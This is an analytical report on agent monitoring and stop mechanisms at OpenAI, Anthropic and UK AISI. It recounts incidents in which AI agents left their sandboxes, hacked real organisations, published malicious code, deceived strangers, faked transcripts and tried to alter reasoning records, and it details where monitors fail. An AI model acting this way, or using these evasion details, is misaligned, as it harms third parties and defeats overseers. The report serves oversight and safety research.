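### Stopping a run from one place

In November OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for stopping research runs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the steps. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. When the job next requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

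The refusal happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. That would have helped in July, when staff were still finding copies of the research models after they thought they had shut down every job. If Control Room breaks, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default. OpenAI applies this protection to all research on its most capable models, known as frontier models, and is extending it to other research.

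The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, so in the imagined case they add almost nothing to the 65 minutes. Cutting off the model's output does not end a program the agent has already started. Someone may still have to shut down the sandbox or cancel a stolen password.

The November rules also shorten the imagined case, because the system pages the security team and automatically stops the job if monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet. The agent that connected at 14:00 would lose access to its model soon after 14:05, while staff were still reading the alert. The 30 minutes for human judgement would matter mainly for less clear-cut alerts. 凤凰网 reports that the monitors can either send an alert or pause a job, depending on the risk. Software therefore has the authority to halt a job too, and after an automatic stop a person's main task is to decide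 what happens next.

### Anthropic's rules end the task before a person responds

Anthropic relies less on human judgement during a run. Its classifier, a model trained to recognise particular behaviour, monitors for agents that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape, or unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic now uses this classifier in its internal cyber evaluations. It also uses a similar one in higher-risk training environments, modified so that training does not reward the model for evading it.

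Anthropic sets a slightly looser rule for outside testers. It asks them to run a monitor over the model's thinking, actions and network activity, and to tell the monitor which targets and actions are permitted. If a run goes beyond these, the monitor should flag it to a human and end the exercise. Anthropic does not ask these testers to block forbidden actions before they happen, so the first one may succeed.

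| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, November | Anthropic, own cyber evaluations | Anthropic, outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | Training and evaluations with tools at Sol's level or above; all tool use by Astra | Research on frontier models | Internal cyber evaluations | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models with reduced safeguards |
| What watches | Layers of automated monitors | Layers of automated monitors | Classifier | Model-based or rule-based monitor |
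| Time limit | 30 minutes to alert, 30 minutes to decide | 35 seconds from stop order to halt | Before the action runs | "Real time", with no figure |
| What or who stops the run | Safety, security and research teams | Monitoring system or staff | Classifier | Monitor |
| If staff are unsure | They are expected to pause | A job that reaches the internet stops anyway | The task has already ended | The exercise should already have ended |

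Anthropic's approach loses a run whenever the classifier raises a false alarm, which is a minor loss in an evaluation that testers can repeat. OpenAI's August rules protect runs from false alarms by giving people time to check, but a real breach can continue while they do. Neither approach calls in a person if the software detects nothing.

Anthropic has also found that people can be too ready to dismiss an alert. Before the incidents, its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes rejected the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. These flags concerned the quality of training tasks, not an agent attacking a server, but reviewing them requires the same kind of judgement that OpenAI asks its teams to make in half an hour.

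### Conditions for resuming work

Restarting a whole programme of training or testing after an incident is a harder decision than restarting one run after a false alarm, and developers have published less about what they need to see before they do it.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, prioritizing safety and alignment work. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. The conditions for that run included stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence that the model behaved as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security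 requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

OpenAI based part of its case for releasing Astra on tests built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets placed in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These tests only showed how Astra behaves in a simulation of an attack OpenAI already knew about. About three weeks after the big training run restarted, a different flaw let a research model reach the internet.

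OpenAI then paused its most capable models again, from 20 September to 1 October, and added blocks in two independent layers. During this pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to set out their safety evidence in a structured document before continuing a frontier training run. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework.

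The November document adds a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move between stages. A model starts in isolated research, moves to use by staff, and may then go to the public. Before leaving isolation, it must go through tests of its behaviour and of how easily monitors can read it. Some of these tests replay records of earlier coding work. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

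OpenAI makes these decisions internally. An advisory group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI has not published a numerical standard that outsiders could use to determine in advance whether a paused run should restart.

Anthropic's conditions are more concrete for evaluations. It resumed its internal cyber tests after deploying the classifier, checking recent transcripts for escapes, and moving high-risk sandboxes to stronger isolation. It found no case in the transcripts of a model breaking out of its sandbox tools to reach forbidden outside systems, although models had taken advantage of several configuration mistakes. Outside testers could resume under the new practices, which require them to verify the sandbox before every evaluation, confirm that each task can be solved,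 and phrase limits as instructions. For example, a prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet.

If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. Most reinforcement learning has resumed, but some high-risk environments must wait for a manual review and others for a better classifier.

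UK AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions during tests in which they were deliberately given internet access. On 1 October, AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations "and the work that remains".

### Runs that the rules may miss

Before the incidents, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI admits that the monitors "were not applied to all inference and training runs using tools", and they did not cover the ExploitGym evaluations. Its monitors were good by the standards of the time, but the company had misjudged where it needed them.

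Coverage has since grown. OpenAI now monitors frontier models in most internal and external uses, including all internal use with tools, according to 日本時事新聞. It is unclear how much of the company's work that is. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI gave the computing used for monitoring as a share of the computing it monitors, but did not say how much of its total computing it monitors.

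Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The Office of Rep. Casar said nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents. That is a fair criticism of the old arrangements, since Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. The new classifier should catch an unexpected internet connection, which all three incidents involved.

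It would probably not have caught the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The task was not a cyber evaluation, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had permission to visit web pages, so there was no escape or unexpected connection to detect. Anthropic has extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier models as agents, but this monitoring is done offline, from records, after the run. It could shorten a delay like the 72 days that the tip went unnoticed, but it could not stop a form from being sent.

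Rules for outside testers are also limited because they come from the company that supplies the model. Anthropic's practices apply when Irregular tests an unreleased Claude model with reduced cyber safeguards, but not when it tests another company's model in the same environment. In August OpenAI promised its testing partners "recommended security controls", but this wording does not make clear whether a partner could decline them.

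Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told journalists on 29 September that models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan suggested that this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but did not name one. At the same briefing, his GovAI colleague Sam Manning said that agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to alter the records of their reasoning.

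Chan's remark fits what both companies have admitted about the summer, but it is weaker evidence about the rules that came afterwards, because Chan does not specify which safeguards were missing or when. The kind of safeguard also matters, since testers have a reason to switch off a filter that would block the hacking they want to measure, but much less reason to run without a monitor that stops the agent only when it leaves the test. After Anthropic introduced such monitors, staff could still bypass them by accident, and on 31 August the company was building controls to prevent employees from running agents with weaker protections.

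## The case for a person watching each run

After AISI disclosed what its agents had done, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that the usual way of running hacking tests is indefensible. He wants every tester to monitor their tests and have the power to stop the agent. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that AISI's experiment was reasonable practice, but that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

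Neither of them insists on a human. Martin complains that there wasn't "someone, or something" watching, so software that could stop a run would satisfy him. That is also why he can call the problem surprisingly easy to fix. It would be harder if every run needed its own member of staff.

The stricter view, that a person should watch each run, draws on general arguments for human oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) describes such oversight as an added layer of safety, in which people detect malfunctions and step in. Supporters of watching each run argue that a person can notice behaviour no detector was built for, can judge whether an action fits the purpose of the test, has different blind spots from an AI monitor, and can be held accountable for letting a run continue.

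### Human vigilance in the AISI incident

AISI wrote that several of its agents' attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". In the most serious case, the maintainer of a public software project rejected malicious code that an agent was promoting under false names. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment made for such files.

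Neither of these people worked for AISI or was watching the run. The maintainer had one proposed change to consider, and the agent's code could not enter the project without approval. This was step approval by an outsider, which is much easier than following an agent through hundreds of turns. The episode is good evidence for human judgment but weaker evidence for live watching. AISI's remedy is monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, but AISI does not say that a person will do the monitoring.

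Martin believes the incident would not have happened if AISI had made this change right after OpenAI's disclosure, a week before the test. That claim is too strong for a human watcher, who would see the first forbidden action only after the agent had taken it. But the agent took many steps in trying to get its code accepted, so a watcher would have had many chances to stop it.

### Behaviour that no detector was built for

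A person can notice an error that a check of the final answer misses. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test from a biology laboratory in which an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to stand for the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the true average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The scientists found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

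They did so after the run, because this laboratory does not watch its agents continuously. The example shows that a human reader is valuable, but not that the reader has to watch live.

People also miss things when they oversee only one run. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The team checked on the agent once a day. It gave Apple a made-up phone number instead of asking for the real one, and the team noticed only in a later round of review. The researchers concluded that a second agent, reading the first one's actions in real time, could usefully complement human review.

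The agent took 45 minutes to build and submit the app, so a daily check had little chance of catching the number before Apple received it. This is stronger evidence against occasional checking than against continuous watching.

A person assigned to watch one run can also miss problems that span several runs. One of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. Someone watching the first run could have seen the offer, and someone watching a later run could have seen an agent use an account it had not created, but neither would have seen both.

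### Judging whether an action fits the test

Irregular says monitoring has to account for how each evaluation is designed in order to separate the attacks a hacking test permits from real ones. A person who knows the test can do this.

In one of Irregular's scenarios, the agent had to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Its instructions gave the company's name and the target's addresses inside Irregular's own network. In a handful of runs, the agent targeted a real website with the same name instead. Anyone with the list of addresses could have seen the mistake, but a simple program could have done so faster by comparing the addresses.

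Human judgment matters more when nobody has written down the relevant limit. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. A filter that checks for broken instructions would therefore have had no rule to apply. A person would probably have seen at once that pressuring a stranger under false names was not part of the exercise. An AI monitor might have detected this too, if its designers had told it the purpose of the test.

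Familiarity with a test can also mislead the person watching it. This may have happened in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking evaluation continue after an alert. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Vaughan found that people had repeatedly judged technical problems to be manageable, and that each decision to proceed became a reason to accept the next problem. Someone who has watched fifty hacking runs knows what a normal one looks like, and may therefore let the first bad one continue.

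### Different blind spots

The best evidence that people catch what AI monitors miss comes from an exercise published by UK AISI, in which AI models judged the safety of agents' transcripts. One model disagreed with human annotators about 23% of the time and another about 28%. In most languages the models were more lenient than the annotators, because they overlooked nuances and inconsistencies. The conclusion was that such models could not yet reliably replace human evaluators.

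These figures don't transfer directly to current monitors, because the exercise identifies the models only by letters. It also measured the models against the annotators, so it could not reveal the annotators' own mistakes. Still, a person who is stricter than the monitor adds some benefit. The AI judges differed noticeably, which suggests that a tester could get some of the same benefit by adding a second, different model.

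Having different blind spots from an AI reviewer doesn't help a person if the record is false. Some of OpenAI's agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while another ran, which could deceive a person as easily as an AI.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Martin argues that every agent should have an owner who is responsible for what it does. He takes the idea from Jack Watling, a military researcher at the Royal United Services Institute. If a commander bombs a building that turns out to be full of civilians, the commander is responsible, and Watling says the same is true if the commander sends in a swarm of robots instead. Martin praises AISI for accepting responsibility for its agents' actions.

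This argument puts responsibility on the organisation, which can accept it whether or not anyone was watching. A live watcher makes responsibility more specific, because an identifiable person decided at a particular time, on particular evidence, to let the run continue. Similarly, Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to be able to withhold approval for restarting work after a failure, and the company to record its evidence and reasons.

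It would be hard to hold one person to account for the summer's events in this way. Singh points out that a researcher reading a transcript could see odd behaviour, security staff could see suspicious use of credentials, and the people running the servers could see a faulty service. None of them had all the evidence, and a person can fairly answer for a decision only if the evidence reached them.

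### The officer who can destroy a rocket

Rocket launches are a precedent for giving one person this job. On the US Space Force's launch ranges, a range safety officer (officially the mission flight control officer) monitors the rocket and can order its destruction if it threatens people on the ground. From 1988 to November 1999, the two main ranges carried out 604 launches, including missile tests, and officers sent 22 destruct commands, according to the National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000).

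Much of the officer's decision is made before the launch. Analysts work out where falling debris could do harm and draw "destruct lines" on the officer's display. The display also shows the rocket's instantaneous impact point, roughly where it would come down if its engines stopped then. If valid data show that this point will cross a line, the officer may end the flight. The rules of Space Systems Command (2022), the part of the Space Force that runs the ranges, also let the officer use judgment when a rocket is flying erratically but has not broken any set limit, and they cover a rocket whose performance is unknown but which could still break a limit.

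The ranges required at least two independent sources of tracking data, so the officer did not have to trust a single instrument. According to the National Research Council, losing all of these sources was reason enough to end a flight, even if nothing suggested that the rocket was off course. The Council also found that a rocket's own guidance data need checking against other sources. In March 1990, a missile's guidance data indicated a safe condition while its impact point was moving rapidly off the planned path.

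Under the rules, the officer alone decides whether to end the flight and triggers the destruction. The rules also require the officer's communications to be recorded continuously, from ten minutes before launch until the officer's responsibility ends, so investigators can reconstruct the decision.

Agent tests have some of these features. In a test meant to be offline, any contact with an outside address clearly crosses the line. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who are still unsure about an alert are expected to pause the run, which is close to how the range treats unknown performance. But once a tester grants internet access, no single measure shows that a run has crossed the line the way the impact point does on the range, since an agent writing to a stranger may be asking a harmless question or preparing a fraud.

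Independent data about a run often exist, but the person who needs them can't always see them. A transcript is rather like a rocket's own guidance data, and network logs can serve as the second source. In both the Hugging Face and AISI incidents, an alert from network or account monitoring led to the discovery, and the people who received it then had to find out what the agents were doing.

Sole authority is the feature most clearly missing, since OpenAI's August rules leave open who decides if the teams that receive an alert disagree. According to Singh, the company says it is clarifying who may stop an evaluation and who may authorise it to resume. Testers have less excuse than rocket ranges for leaving this vague, because ending a run by mistake does far less damage than destroying a working rocket.

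The precedent also has limits as an argument for human watchers. The National Research Council notes that rockets often exploded or broke up before the officer could react. Some rockets now carry an autonomous safety system loaded with the range's rules as data files. For those flights, Space Systems Command requires live information on the ground mainly for awareness and emergency response. Range safety thus lets software make the decision on some flights when people can write the criteria in advance.

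### When the watcher only takes the blame

The main objection to naming a human overseer is that it can give someone responsibility without giving them any power. Passi and Singh use the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure that others shaped, much as part of a car absorbs a crash. They argue that companies building agents often treat the user as the safety mechanism. The user gets a pause button and requests for approval, but too little information to know when to pause or refuse.

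They say effective oversight requires knowing what the agent can do and how it fails, observing what it is doing, controlling what it may do, and being able to intervene in time. In the systems they observed, builders concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of what an agent has done.

In one example, researchers gave a team of five agents a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it, and checking their work meant reading 7,230 words. A person watching live has to keep up with this kind of record while it is still growing.

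Passi and Singh studied scientists using agents, not safety staff watching hacking tests, and most of their cases involve reviewing finished work. The objection still applies to test runs. If a junior employee watching a run has no list of permitted targets and has to ask a manager before stopping it, the company has someone to blame but has hardly made the run safer.

But this is an argument against a badly designed job, and Passi and Singh themselves say human oversight will always be necessary. Manheim and Homewood also accept that a person in the loop can exercise real control if the organisation designs for it and can give a substantive argument that the arrangement works. The best reply to the objection is therefore to specify the overseer's job.

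The watcher needs to see a few important signs as well as a scrolling log. In the fly laboratory, the lead researcher checked another analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines did not alternate, something had already gone wrong. A similar display for a hacking test might show every outside address the agent has contacted, every account it has created and every message it has sent to a person. This information should come from a source the agent cannot edit, and the watcher should also see warnings from related runs.

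The watcher has to know what the test is for, which targets and methods are permitted, whether the task can be solved within those limits, and how this model has misbehaved before.

The watcher also needs the authority to stop the run without asking anyone, and to cancel the agent's credentials. Passi and Singh add that organisations should say who may inspect records, demand a rerun or escalate a concern, and should give overseers time and training instead of adding the work to a full workload. If a manager can overrule a stop, the record should name the manager, so that it is clear who is responsible for the decision.

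### Watching only some runs

Few testers could meet these conditions for thousands of runs at once, and a person's attention can lapse even during a single run. Several narrower arrangements involve a person only when judgment matters most. Manheim and Homewood see promise in "variable autonomy", where the human's role ranges from stepping in when needed to making every important decision, as long as the person can understand the situation quickly enough.

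Testers could assign a person to watch the riskiest tests. Anthropic already asks for close human supervision when a tester tells a model to try to break out of its sandbox. Testers could extend this to any run that combines open internet access with disabled safety filters. AISI now says it will justify internet access each time, and that would be a natural time to assign a watcher.

A tester could also watch the first runs of a new model or test environment. This should be good at finding faults that affect every run, such as an open connection or an impossible task, but it is much less reliable for rare behaviour. At AISI's rate of ten bad runs in 122, someone watching ten runs chosen at random would have had about a 59% chance of seeing at least one. At Irregular's rate of fewer than one in 10,000, someone watching 100 runs would have at best about a 1% chance.

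Kapoor and colleagues used a version of this in their App Store test. They did two dry runs, without using Apple's submission system, to find faults in the setup.

Requiring approval for actions that are hard to undo is the arrangement closest to what stopped AISI's agent. The agent works alone until it tries to publish a package, submit a form or write to a real person, and then it waits for approval. Kapoor and colleagues required their agent to get approval before releasing the app, and it did. The invented phone number still reached Apple because it was in the earlier submission for review, which did not need approval. A tester using this method has to treat every message to an outsider as something that may be impossible to take back, including messages that look like paperwork.

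## The case for automated monitors that call a person

If people watch only the riskiest runs, the others still need supervision. Software can read every run and call a person when something looks suspicious. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies already use a separate AI model to review transcripts of what agents have done and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the activity is concerning and choose a response. This monitoring is offline, meaning that the monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted. A live monitor reads the run while it is in progress, and some can stop the agent without waiting for a person.

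Before the incidents of 2026, *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023) proposed a monitor for tests on the open internet that would check the agent's actions in context and stop the test if the agent crossed a strict safety boundary. By December 2026 it was typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, alongside ordinary network monitoring, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

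AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that nobody can contain or control what they can't see, which is a reason to put monitoring first. In the tests at Irregular, for example, Anthropic believed that the environments were offline. Monitoring the agents' activity would have shown that they weren't, although a simple connection test beforehand could have shown it too. Verma also thinks that our ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do. That is a reason to invest in monitors, but also to doubt that the present ones are good enough to rely on.

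### Coverage, attention and speed

When Anthropic widened its search for incidents in August, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read them at one minute each. Without an automated monitor, realistically, nobody would read most runs.

Software also doesn't get bored, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic has published a timeline of one of the runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. For its first 1,807 actions, the agent attacked its permitted target, a fictional company, without success. Between actions 1,816 and 1,838, it found and attacked a real company with almost the same name. By action 1,861 it had downloaded all the users' email addresses, and by action 1,912 it had deleted a user's account. A person watching this run would have had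 to sit through about 1,800 actions of legitimate hacking and then notice the change within a few dozen.

A monitor that checks each action before it runs can also prevent the first harmful one, which a person watching usually can't. Speed mattered less when Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, because even a slow reader would have had time to stop it. The agent reached the internet at action 30 and had settled on its plan by action 69, but it published nothing until about action 1,400 because it had trouble registering an account.

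### OpenAI's stages, from detector to page

OpenAI's system runs a check that needs little computation on everything, then runs more computationally intensive checks on whatever the first one flags. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and to produce each token it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. The first stage uses detectors called activation classifiers to check these numbers at every token. The model computes the numbers anyway, so checking them adds relatively little work. The detectors also don't have to rely on the agent's account of what it is doing.

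If a detector flags a possible problem, the system passes it to an automated investigator, and then to more sophisticated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators read the agent's tool actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI has them look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

Suppose an agent in an offline hacking test requests a list of files from a package server. Programmers do this routinely, so the command alone reveals little. But a detector flags the model's internal activity, and an investigator reviews the run so far. It finds that the agent's task has nothing to do with packages and that the agent has already tried two other ways of getting online. A more expensive investigator also classifies this as a probable breach of a critical boundary. The system then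 pages staff, who have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the run.

The investigators never examine activity that the detectors let through, so it makes sense to set the detectors to react too often and let the later stages discard the false alarms. OpenAI's August announcement does not report how often any stage misses a real problem. Its best evidence is the later, probably generous estimate that the system would have paged staff before agents got into Hugging Face.

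### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing a model does to produce output. If the agents in an evaluation use 1,000 hours of processor time, monitoring them takes about another 200 hours.

Monitoring in stages reduces the computing needed. Suppose, hypothetically, that the agents use 1,000 hours of computing and the detectors use 5% as much, or 50 hours, to inspect all their activity. The detectors pass on 5% of that activity, and investigating it takes three times as much computing as the agents used to produce it. This adds 150 hours, for a total of 200. Without the detectors, the investigators would have to examine everything, which would take 3,000 hours.

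The saving depends on how much activity the detectors flag as suspicious. If they sent investigators 20% of the activity in a hacking test, the investigators would need 600 hours and the overhead would rise to 65%. OpenAI says the actual overhead varies substantially across training and evaluation work, and differences in how much gets flagged may be one reason.

Live monitoring can also slow a test run, since an agent has to wait if a monitor checks each action before it runs. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, which introduces a commercial monitor for agents, describes the aim as high fidelity balanced against cost and delay. A tester who can't accept the delay can let the agent continue while the monitor checks its actions, but then the first harmful action may go through.

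### What a monitor does when it flags something

After its agents acted against real people in July, AISI committed to three changes before resuming its riskiest cyber tests, including real-time monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that all three are now in place. In the design AISI calls typical, one agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. Such a monitor can follow written instructions on almost any subject, for instance that the agent may download tools but must not write to strangers.

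Anthropic's real-time classifier is narrower and checks only for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It should catch a breakout early in a test that is meant to be offline. It would have been less useful in AISI's July tests, because those agents were allowed to use the internet and the harm came from what they did there.

Anthropic has checked how four kinds of monitor would have handled its first three incidents. The real-time classifier blocks a flagged action and ends the task. The cyber classifiers that protect Anthropic's released models from misuse can end a session after a single flagged turn. Auto mode, in the coding product Claude Code, blocks a dangerous action and gives the agent the reason, but lets the agent continue. After three blocks in a row, it passes the decision to the user. The offline monitor, Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a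 filter, flags transcripts afterwards.

| Monitor | Claude Opus 4.7, attack on a real company | Claude Mythos 5, malicious package | Internal research model, break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifier | Reliably caught | Reliably caught | Reliably caught |
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 55% of actions blocked | 66% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
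| Offline monitor | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | About 1% of actions flagged | Flagged, largely because the model described the harm |

The real-time classifier did best, but Anthropic built it after the incidents to catch this sort of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of failure. The cyber classifiers and auto mode are a fairer test because Anthropic designed them for other purposes, and their results show how much performance can depend on the run.

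Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs to see what the agents would do after auto mode refused an action. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went back to gathering information. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. Anthropic thinks auto mode would broadly have stopped Mythos 5, but did not run enough tests to measure how often it would have got through.

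Warnings also seem to wear off. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope just before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This favours monitors that end the run, since they don't depend on the agent continuing to obey.

### Telling permitted attacks from forbidden ones

Irregular objects to existing monitors mainly because they flag most of the attacks that are a legitimate part of a hacking test. Anthropic's results support this. Its cyber classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript, before the instructions ended, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. In a real test, they would have ended the run before the agent did anything. Even when Anthropic applied them only to the agents' actions, they flagged many turns from before the agents reached the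 internet. Anthropic uses neither these classifiers nor auto mode in its hacking tests because they flag too much.

AISI had faced the same problem. It explained in its incident report that live monitoring of cyber tests is difficult because both expected and unauthorised behaviour can involve offensive hacking.

The usual reply is that the tester can tell the monitor what the test allows. Anthropic already asks outside testers to do this, and Irregular agrees that monitoring must fit the design of each evaluation. Apollo Research's product lets an organisation list its boundaries, such as which code is public and which systems are in live use, and set stricter rules for some teams. With such a list, the monitor only has to check whether the target and method are allowed, rather than whether an action is an attack.

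This reply is convincing where software can check the limits, such as the network addresses in Irregular's test. A list of permitted company names might not have protected the real company that Opus 4.7 attacked, because its name was nearly identical to the fictional one.

Someone also has to write down the limits that the monitor enforces. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt did not state which systems were in scope or restrict where Claude could search for the flag. A monitor that took its rules from those prompts would have had the information that the test was supposed to be offline, but no list of targets to enforce.

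A monitor can also become too permissive. Anthropic instructs auto mode not to block the intended activities of a hacking exercise. Anthropic suspects this is partly why auto mode blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, in a run that looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. Telling a monitor that hacking is acceptable is riskier than telling it which machines the agent may hack.

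Tests that allow internet access are the hardest to monitor because no list can cover everything an agent might do, as AISI found when its agents invented false identities. In these tests, a monitor needs to be able to send unclear cases to someone who knows the test's purpose.

### The incident that Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic's July search of 141,006 runs found three incidents but missed a fourth. Anthropic had relied on an "agentic search", in which AI does the searching, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation.

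The run took place in January with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which cut off the target and made the task impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's setup stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times. Between attempts, it found a way onto the internet, broke into another organisation's computer, found a password that gave it administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the agent used up its token allowance.

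Anthropic is less worried about this agent's behaviour than about the other three, because the agent tried to stop. The case is at least as worrying for oversight, since any reader, human or automated, had eight chances to see that the agent was trying to quit and couldn't. A monitor designed to look only for attacks might not have flagged any of them, because asking to stop isn't suspicious. Testers could have a monitor alert a person whenever an agent tries to abandon a task and fails.

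Anthropic then searched a much larger set of 481 million transcripts. It included all transcripts from the team that attacks Anthropic's own models to find weaknesses, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of agents that work under other agents. Software picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

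The search found the four known incidents again, which is a useful check, but four is a small sample. Its first stage could also have discarded a serious incident that left no web or network address in the transcript. On 28 September, less than three weeks after publishing these results, Anthropic discovered that Claude had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic may consider this less severe than the four break-ins, or the search may not have included the test in which it happened.

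Monitors therefore offer complete coverage only if someone gives them a complete list of runs. The July search appears to have failed at this step, before Claude's ability to recognise an attack became relevant. Similarly, OpenAI had capable monitors before the Hugging Face incident but had not applied them to the evaluation that went wrong. A tester can reduce this risk by making monitoring a condition of starting a run, so that nobody has to remember to add it.

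### Weaknesses that monitor and agent share

If the monitor and the agent are similar models with similar training, they may make the same mistakes. A monitor that also reads the agent's reasoning may adopt errors from it. This appears to have happened when Anthropic tested its offline monitor on the Mythos 5 run. The agent kept stating that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted that the activity was permitted and flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning, leaving only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

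The same monitor did far better with different material, so its underlying ability was evidently not the main problem. Another of Anthropic's experiments supports this. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly described what it saw as evidence of the real internet only about 1% of the time. Anthropic later showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. A copy of the agent can therefore notice evidence that the agent explained away, as long as it doesn't start from the agent's interpretation.

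But hiding the reasoning from every monitor would be a mistake. In the internal research model's run, the offline monitor would probably have missed the incident if the agent hadn't noticed and described the harm it caused. The user's messages, the actions and their results did not trigger a flag. A tester could have one monitor read the reasoning and another read only the actions, and send the run to a person if the two disagree, though this would add to the cost.

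A person who answers an alert by reading the agent's reasoning may be misled in the same way as the monitor. In July Anthropic reported, mostly because Claude had said so, that Claude had believed its targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now considers the behaviour misaligned, because the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

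Both developers reply that no monitor should be the only safeguard. OpenAI combines monitoring with training that makes harmful actions less likely and with limits on what its models can access. Its activation classifiers should also help, because they provide evidence besides the agent's words, but methods for interpreting a model's internal activity have limits. Anthropic used different tools of this kind to study the Mythos 5 run and found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. One of those tools can produce false explanations.

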